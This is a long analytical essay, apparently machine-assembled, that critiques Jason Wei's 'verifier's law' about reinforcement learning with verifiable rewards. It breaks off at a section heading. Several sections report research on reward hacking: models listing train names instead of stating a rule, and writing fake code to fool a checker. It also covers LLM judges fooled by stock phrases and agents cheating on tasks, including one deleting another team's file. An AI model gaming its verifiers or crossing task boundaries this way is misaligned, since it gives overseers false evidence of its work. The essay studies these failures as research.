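# Objections to Jason Wei's verifier's law and the limits of the law

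## What the verifier's law claims

The verifier's law is the claim that the easier it is to check whether a task has been done well, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Jason Wei argued for it in a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. At Google Brain, Wei co-invented chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and at OpenAI he helped create the o1 model and Deep Research, according to Sungsoo Kim (2025), in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025*. By October 2025 he was at Meta.

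Language models get most of their knowledge from predicting text. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or another AI model. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described it as the major new stage of training in 2025. If Wei is right, anyone who wants to know where AI will improve next should look for tasks with good verifiers.

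Wei's law consists of two claims. The first is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". The second is a forecast that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Either could be true without the other. Training might get easier as checking gets easier, even if no model can solve some easily checked problems. Or AI might eventually solve everything checkable, even if verifiability explains little about how much work each task took.

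### Solving and checking

Some tasks take far more work to solve than to check, and Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a filled grid is trivial. Other tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for the general population. Still other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to solve.

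The gap in difficulty between solving and verifying also appears when language models do the checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how accurately models solved tasks with how accurately they judged solutions. Sudoku, a family of logic puzzles and two sets of maths problems were easier to verify, relative to how hard they were to solve, than the other tasks, which included matrix multiplication.

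Trainers can also widen the gap by preparing a way to check answers in advance. Checking a competition maths problem by reading the solution is tedious, but an answer key makes the check instant, and a good set of test cases does the same for code. Yegon Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that become checkable only through privileged information, such as an answer key. This distinction matters for Wei's forecast because an answer key exists only if somebody has already solved the problem, whereas a new sudoku solution can be checked against the rules. Training on problems with keys may well help a model solve new ones, but that depends on the skill carrying over, and nobody can verify the new answers in the same way.

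Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast to verify:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable to verify:** many checks can run at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

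The diet fails on speed, and a trial of it would also give noisy results. Sudoku has the first four properties, but a right-or-wrong check of a finished grid lacks the last, a continuous score. Wei concedes that most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, lack it too, but answers that averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems produces one. This is only a partial answer, because the average ranks models but doesn't show which of two failed attempts at one problem came closer. Alperen Keles, whose post on verifiability Wei recommends, raises the same difficulty about proof checkers, which can confirm a finished proof but can't show the prover halfway through whether the path is a good one.

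### One step of training

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem. The verifier compares each final answer with the key and rewards the attempt with 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. If only the third and sixth attempts are right, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which average 0.25.

The training program now compares each attempt with the group. In the simplest version, which *VERPO* (2026) uses, it subtracts the average from each reward:

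advantage = reward − group average

Each right attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the two right attempts slightly more likely and the text of the six wrong ones slightly less likely, with a limit on how large one update can be. A right attempt gets less credit as the model solves the problem more often. If the model later gets three out of eight right, the average rises to 0.375 and each right attempt gets only +0.625.

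*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant that also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43. The advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58, but the direction of the change is the same. Both versions reward the attempt as a whole, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

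If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model also learns nothing if all eight succeed. He and colleagues found this complete loss of signal in 28–45% of training batches when they trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths, even though the verifier worked correctly. A good verifier doesn't help with a problem the model never gets right, so Wei's law depends heavily on its condition that a task be "possible to solve".

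### The argument and its support

Wei's case for the law comes down to three premises:

1. Whatever people can measure, they can optimise. Wei takes this from the history of deep learning and hedges it with "virtually".
2. Being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to build a training environment for reinforcement learning.
3. Neural networks learn most when the five properties hold, because training can then take many steps and each step carries a lot of signal.

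Wei considers the last of these the most basic reason verifiability matters. He adds that speed of iteration explains why progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

Wei offers two kinds of evidence. The first is that most benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and AI has so far solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it means the benchmarks seldom included hard-to-verify tasks.

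The second is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Wei describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidates. A language model proposes changes to the program, the evaluator runs and scores the result, and promising versions go into a database that supplies material for the next round of proposals. AlphaEvolve found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method had needed for 56 years. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in 20%. A scheduling rule the system discovered recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing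 resources.

These results strongly support the premise that people can optimise what they can measure. They give weaker support to a law about *training*, because the loop improves the stored programs and leaves the language model unchanged. Wei partly acknowledges this when he says that AlphaEvolve can be seen as "overfitting" to a single problem. He replies that one solution is enough when the problem is valuable and unsolved. That is fair for a matrix algorithm, but it does not show that a model trained on checkable tasks acquires a skill it can use elsewhere.

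AlphaEvolve's later results support the fifth property. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran the system on 67 problems. One was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score was the number of touching cylinders, but a continuous score computed from the distances between them made the search faster and more successful. More generally, AlphaEvolve excelled at problems with a smooth score to improve and sometimes struggled with the others. It also occasionally exploited loopholes in the verifiers.

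Wei's example from AlphaEvolve is the task of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. He says it has all five properties, but the example is less clear-cut than he suggests. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) lists the records for the side of the outer hexagon. The best human packing had 3.9434, and AlphaEvolve reduced that to 3.9301. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues then reached 3.9249 with off-the-shelf optimisation software and no language model (*Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, 2026), and Kravatskiy and colleagues reached 3.9245 with a new system in which a language model writes parts of the search program.

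A computer can confirm in moments that a packing is valid and beats the record, but it cannot as easily confirm that the packing is the smallest possible, which the problem requires. For a related problem, packing circles of varying sizes into a square, Berthold and colleagues note that proofs of optimality exist only for some trivial cases. So the hexagon task has Wei's five properties if the goal is a better packing, but lacks at least one of them if the goal is the best. His forecast that AI will "solve" such problems therefore depends on taking "solve" to mean finding a better packing. The success of ordinary solvers also suggests that having an exact, quickly computed score helps any optimisation method, including AI.

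From this, Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. The image was already in use, and Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces it to a study that Ethan Mollick co-wrote. The prediction goes further than the law itself, because it also requires that training on verifiable tasks improves AI much more at those tasks than at others.

### What the wording leaves open

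"Proportional" suggests a quantity, but Wei gives no unit for one, and he doesn't weight the five properties on his checklist. Readers can't tell from the post whether a fast but noisy check makes a task more verifiable than a slow, exact one, or how much easier training should become when a check takes one second instead of ten.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the idea of objective truth more exact. It defines a task as fully verifiable when the question completely determines the answer, and it proves that no verifier with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate when people disagree irreducibly about the answer. This definition does not measure how easily a model can be trained on a task. The paper notes that even a fully verifiable task may be computationally intractable.

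Wei also doesn't say what else has to stay equal. A study by He and colleagues compared 245 training runs that varied the size of the model, the difficulty of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. How often groups of attempts were all correct or all wrong early in training accounted for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. All the runs used maths problems with automatic right-or-wrong checks, so differences in verifiability can explain little of that variation. The most defensible reading of Wei's first claim is therefore that a better verifier makes training easier, other things being equal.

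It is also unclear how many tasks count as easy to verify. Wei includes building a website like Instagram, arguing that any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Keles tentatively believes that language models can succeed wherever there is a perfect oracle, a source of feedback that is always correct about whether the result is right, but he thinks virtually no useful area of software engineering has one. Someone glancing at a web page can spot a misplaced button but can't see how the server behaves under load. In a follow-up, Keles doubts that two people would even write the same tests for the same system. If Keles is right, Wei's forecast could be correct but apply to little of what programmers do.

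Finally, the law is about *ease*. It implies that training AI directly on hard-to-verify tasks should take more effort, but AI could still improve at them. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy to verify. Wei expects solvable problems with all five properties to be solved within a few years, but he sets no such date for tasks that merely count as easy to verify. An unsolved task of that kind therefore doesn't disprove the forecast, because it could still be solved later.

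Karpathy proposed a similar idea in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He called verifiability the feature that best predicts whether AI will automate a task, and said a verifiable task must let an AI start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. For other tasks, he says AI must rely on generalisation or imitation. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy expects AI to automate everything eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order.

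The main objections to Wei's law attack different premises. Some critics point to verifiers that reward wrong answers. They dispute that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to having a training environment, since a check that works well on ordinary attempts may fail once a model trains against it. Others dispute that people can optimise whatever they can measure. They argue that RLVR mostly draws out abilities the model already had, so the starting model limits how much training can improve it. And if skills without a good verifier improve anyway, the premise that networks learn most under the five properties explains less than Wei thinks, and the jagged edge may be smoother than he predicts.

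## Verifiers that reward wrong answers

Wei's second premise is that a way to verify solutions is equivalent to an environment for reinforcement learning. That holds only if most of the attempts a verifier accepts are ones people wanted. Software is a good place to check this because developers already train and compare models on code by running tests.

### Tests that accept bad code

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the maintainers of software projects would accept code that passes automated tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model writes patches for real issues from open-source projects and an automated grader runs tests on them. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

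METR also gave the maintainers human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour can't catch. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue at all, and these were clear false positives.

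METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The study shows that the tests were weak, but not that any model gamed them deliberately.

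OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes similar problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests check too little and pass incomplete fixes, while others fail correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. This weakens Wei's evidence from benchmarks, because a high score doesn't always mean that a model has solved the tasks.

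### Models that game the verifier

A weak test matters more once a model trains against it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and has to write a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the answer labels every train in the puzzle correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, even though the instructions ask for a rule.

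To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed the original check and failed the renamed one. GPT-5 mini gave more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting and none at its lowest, and the full GPT-5 gave 4. Models that the researchers believed had not gone through RLVR gave no such answers. But neither did Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, which had gone through it, so RLVR doesn't always lead to this behaviour.

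A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original check kept climbing while the score on the renamed check levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained on the renamed check showed almost no gap. This is one pair of runs on one type of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the verifier.

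A verifier can also check answers correctly and still reward bad ones. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied training that rewards a model for meeting checkable constraints, such as including exactly five numbers in its answer. Across five model set-ups, training raised the average constraint score from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while answer quality, as rated by an LLM judge, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The models did meet more constraints, but the reward did not depend on whether they answered the question.

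Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

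Gray Swan's definition covers not only fooling a verifier but also crossing boundaries, as when an agent freed up storage by deleting a file another team was using. The rates also don't show how much of the cheating comes from training, and instructions affect cheating too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Still, the low rates at the top of Gray Swan's list suggest that developers can make cheating rare.

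### Random and exploitable errors

The simplest theory of verifier error assumes that mistakes are random, so that they depend only on whether an attempt is right or wrong. A correct attempt then earns the reward with probability 1 − false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns it with probability equal to the false-positive rate. Since training compares attempts with one another, the strength of the signal is the difference between these two probabilities:

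J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier with a J of 0 accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, and the model learns nothing. If J is below 0, the verifier accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker, which compares final answers with a key, accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. An LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

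- **Rule-based checker:** J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896
- **LLM judge:** J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502

In the earlier example, two of eight attempts were right, and a perfect verifier gave each right attempt an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. With the LLM judge, a right attempt earns 0.838 on average and a wrong one 0.336, so the group average is about 0.46. The average advantages shrink by about half, to +0.38 and −0.13, but keep the same signs. On this theory, a noisy verifier slows training but doesn't change the result.

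In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested what happens when a verifier's errors aren't random. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, a task with an exact verifier, and planted flaws in that verifier. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid the format.

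Exploitable errors did lasting damage, but how much depended on what else the model learned to do while exploiting them. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% after training with a clean verifier and 0.6% after training with one that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model had learned to write text that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, instead of working out the sum. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy still reached 64.3%, since a model can begin with "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic properly.

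The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the error rates as fixed, while a model raises the false-positive rate when it learns to exploit a flaw in the verifier. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the right one. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, which brings J down to roughly 0, and learning stalled. Other runs collapsed even though the false-positive rate started very low. The researchers also found that one flaw caused collapse even though a similar flaw with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau.

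Wei's "low noise" property therefore has to include accuracy on answers the model will only learn to produce later. A developer would probably check for low noise by measuring error rates on a sample of answers, but those later answers aren't available to sample yet. The pattern of errors can also matter more than their frequency, so two verifiers could score the same for noise on Wei's checklist even though one of them would ruin a training run.

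### LLM judges and rubrics

Many useful tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay, have no answer key. Developers can instead use an LLM judge, which reads the question and the response, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. A rubric reward splits that judgment into smaller ones. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for the question, the judge marks each one as met or unmet, and a program combines the marks. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the response includes when to call an ambulance. A response that meets six of eight equally weighted criteria scores 0.75.

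Rubrics make a hard-to-verify task look more like one with Wei's five properties, and training on them has produced some gains. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Viswanathan and colleagues in which training with a checklist-based judge produced better models than training with specialised reward models, even though the judge was less accurate on a standard test of judges. In *Rubrics as rewards* (2026), Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored higher on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than models trained with rubrics written without them (35.9 against 32.0).

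LLM judges make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. The survey cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Both models are old, and newer judges may be harder to fool. But a model can find such weaknesses during training, without anyone attacking the judge on purpose. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the same stock phrase. Judging also gets harder as the model improves. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge without reference answers caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

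Rubrics can fail even when the judge is good. The survey reports the main results of *Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning* (2026), by Mahmoud and colleagues. On medical rubrics, their weaker judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8%, which gives a J of 0.829, far better than the LLM judge on MATH-500. Yet during training, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge stopped this rise but couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. When other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they still preferred the base model's to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

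### How much harm the errors do

Wei's defenders can reply that models tolerate many verifier errors. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were flipped on 40% of training questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although a J of 0.4 predicts slow learning at worst. Some Qwen models also improve when their rewards are random, so part of Qwen2.5-7B's tolerance may come from abilities it had before this training.

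A better reply comes from an experiment that used real tests, flaws included. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 Python tasks. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a much larger set, about 105 per task. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance and used the larger set to score both versions on new tasks.

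The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the false positives were real bugs. But on the new tasks, the model trained with better tests scored only 0.20 points higher, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had chosen beforehand. False positives didn't become more common during training, and the base model already made the same mistakes. Two other model families showed a similarly small difference. This is good evidence that models can still learn from a verifier that accepts some wrong answers, at least models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. Larger models might exploit more of the verifier's flaws.

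Weak tests did little harm here, whereas a single word ruined the arithmetic models. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* that the difference depends on how many problems share the same wrong answer. A model uses the same weights for every problem, so if the verifier accepts the same mistake on many problems, each of them pushes the weights towards it. If the verifier accepts the mistake on one problem but rejects it on the rest, the others push the weights away from it.

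An experiment with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems compared verifiers that had the same initial false-positive rate but different patterns of error. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5% after training. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% after training, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. Changing the size of the training steps could also reverse the direction of change.

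The idea fits the larger studies. In the biggest group of false positives that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no common trick to reinforce. By contrast, writing "python" or listing the trains is a trick that works on every problem. But Li and colleagues offer the idea as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown that it explains what happens in large models.

### Repairing the verifier

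Developers can fix many of these flaws once they know about them. Renaming the trains removed the incentive to list them. Yoon and colleagues changed their reward to account for how likely an answer would be without the constraint. Constraint scores then rose to 34.6 instead of 44.9, and answer quality stayed at 4.6. Gupta and Joshi cite another project that cut exploits of automated graders from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. They warn that only seven studies have tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

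Finding a verifier's flaws requires information from outside the verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer. Suppose that in one case everything the verifier accepts is right, and in another some of it is wrong. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the training records are too, and no program that uses only those records can tell the cases apart. Such a program also can't guarantee that it will make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer too. Independently checking a sample of accepted answers can solve this, and in the paper's experiments it reduced errors while increasing correctness. Wei's second premise should therefore add that an easy-to-run verifier makes a sound training environment only if someone can also use a better method to check what it accepts.

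This applies even to proof checkers, the strictest verifiers available. A checker such as Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. If the formal version contains contradictory assumptions, for example, any conclusion follows from them, so a valid proof shows nothing about the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues that reported 4,833 defects in five formal benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. A mathematician can guard against such defects by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. This is harder when software translates problems in bulk. One system that turned answers into formal statements before proving them had a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted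 were wrong.

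## Whether RLVR adds ability or draws out what is there

A model may learn little from a verifier, even one that never makes a mistake. Keles illustrates this with prime factorisation, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. A computer can check an answer by multiplying the proposed factors and confirming that each one is prime. Finding the factors of a very large number is so much harder that common forms of encryption depend on that difficulty.

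A failed attempt to factor a number also gives almost no clue about how wrong it was. Dividing 10,027, which is 37 × 271, by 36, 37, 38 and 39 leaves remainders of 19, 0, 33 and 4. A score based on the remainder would rank 39 above 36 and 38, although both are closer to 37. In games and programming, by contrast, a learner can compare two attempts and see which choices helped. Keles concludes that AI is limited by whether there is "verifiable progress", not by verifiability alone.

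One objection is that a model could learn to carry out a known factoring algorithm step by step. The factoring example still holds, because the known algorithms become impractically slow on large enough numbers. Keles replies that following an algorithm isn't what people mean when they say a model has got better at something, but this reply is weak because a forecast that AI will solve a task doesn't depend on how it does so.

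### What "possible to solve" means

Wei's forecast covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and he doesn't define the phrase. If it means that a solution exists, factoring qualifies, since every whole number above 1 has prime factors. The forecast then implies that AI will factor numbers of any size, which Keles has good reason to doubt. If the phrase means that a practical method can find the solution, a defender can explain away any failure by saying that no such method exists, so no unsolved problem could refute the forecast. A fair test would use tasks that people have already solved without AI, but that would leave out the open problems that make the forecast interesting.

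Wei has a better defence in the fifth property on the checklist, continuous reward. Factoring has the other four properties but lacks this one, so his more specific forecast, which is about problems with all five, doesn't cover it. His remedy for right-or-wrong tasks, averaging results over many problems, would produce a smooth score for factoring too. But that score could rise because the model factors more of the small numbers, using methods that fail on large ones. Keles's example counts against the idea that easy checking is enough, but not against the five-property version.

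Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) make a similar point mathematically in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* They treat reasoning as a series of choices among skills the model already has, with a reward only for the final answer. At each step, they compare the chance of success when the model picks the right skill with the chance when it doesn't. If the right pick always raises the chance by at least a fixed proportion, training finds the correct sequence, and the number of updates grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length.

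Barzilai and colleagues describe a hard case in which the model has to learn which bits in a string determine the answer. If it chooses wrongly about even one bit, it answers correctly half the time, the same as guessing. With 20 bits and a base model that chooses at random, choosing correctly about one bit multiplies the chance of success by only about 1 + 1/524,288, and training time can grow exponentially with the number of bits. Barzilai and colleagues think most reasoning problems are easier, because a wrong step usually makes a wrong answer more likely.

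### When every attempt fails

Harder problems cause similar trouble even when they have plenty of structure. Suppose a model solves a maths problem once in 10,000 attempts. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.9999⁸, or about 99.92%, and such a group provides no training signal under the group-average method. Only about one group in 1,250 contains a success, so training almost never has a correct attempt to reinforce, even though the problem is solvable and the verifier is perfect.

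This is why some researchers argue that RLVR mainly does elicitation, making a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. To test the idea they use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 roughly measures how many problems the model can solve at all. Training can raise the first while lowering the second. For example, a base model might solve problems A and B 2% of the time each, then after training solve A 90% of the time and B never.

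| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Pass@1 after training | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Pass@256 before training | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Pass@256 after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Anyone who wants a single answer should use the trained model. Someone who can check 256 answers would do better with the base model.

### Base models that catch up

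In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on code, maths, and maths questions with images. The maths models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

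With that many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model did so in five of six clear cases and the trained model in four of six. These samples are small, but the results on code support these findings, since a lucky guess rarely passes a whole set of tests.

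Unlike the RLVR models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training, called distillation, can teach a model new ways of reasoning, whereas current RLVR stays within what the base model can already do. They leave open whether much more RLVR training would change this. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at high k. All the models they tested are now old and small.

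### Rewards without information

Some models improve even when the rewards don't depend on whether their answers are right. Gupta and Joshi describe *Spurious rewards*, a study by Shao and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. Most of the improvement on this benchmark could therefore have happened without a verifier.

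Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to the limit on the size of each update, which can strengthen the model's existing habits, in this case code-style reasoning. Others suspect memorisation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that this kind of training makes the model retrieve stored answers.

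*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment on two versions of an OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, but their results differed. Luck in which answers were rewarded can't explain the difference, so it must come from the models.

Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that Qwen's gains from them largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. A higher score after RLVR therefore doesn't prove that the verifier taught the model anything. But on a benchmark free of memorised problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

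Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on grade-school arithmetic at 13 checkpoints of RLVR. They planted mistakes in its solutions and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. The probes worked about equally well at every checkpoint, even though the model's accuracy with one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Bangera and Gupta infer that RLVR changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

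The study's other results fit elicitation less well than the researchers suggest. They take high pass@256 coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but coverage rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and by the test that Yue and colleagues used, a rise would count against elicitation. They sampled only 128 problems this deeply, so the rise amounts to three problems. The first checkpoint was already 200 steps into RLVR, so the study has no true base model to compare with.

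### Gains that overtraining hides

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@256 can fall while a model learns to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise the figure, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, so the model can fail on other problems it would otherwise have solved.

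They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two fairly hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the decline at high k may therefore come from training for too long.

To look for hidden gains, Chen and colleagues followed 265 problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once. But one success in 256 attempts can easily be luck, and only three of the 70 had five or more correct answers. By epoch 20, the model solved 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

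Chen and colleagues have better evidence from a second experiment, in which they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Under the group-average method, the model would have learned nothing from these problems. Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong answer a negative reward without comparing it with the others in its group, which pushed the model away from its usual mistakes and towards other answers. So whether a model can learn from a group of failures depends partly on the algorithm.

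Eight failures don't prove that a problem was out of reach, though. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight about 99% of the time. Making such rare successes more common would raise pass@256 without adding new ability. The gains from the full method, which concentrates training on problems with few or no successes, were modest. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on four benchmarks, but by at most 0.4 points on three. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. The overtraining argument shows convincingly that a fall in pass@256 doesn't rule out new ability, but it gives less reason to think that RLVR adds much.

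### Helping the model to a first success

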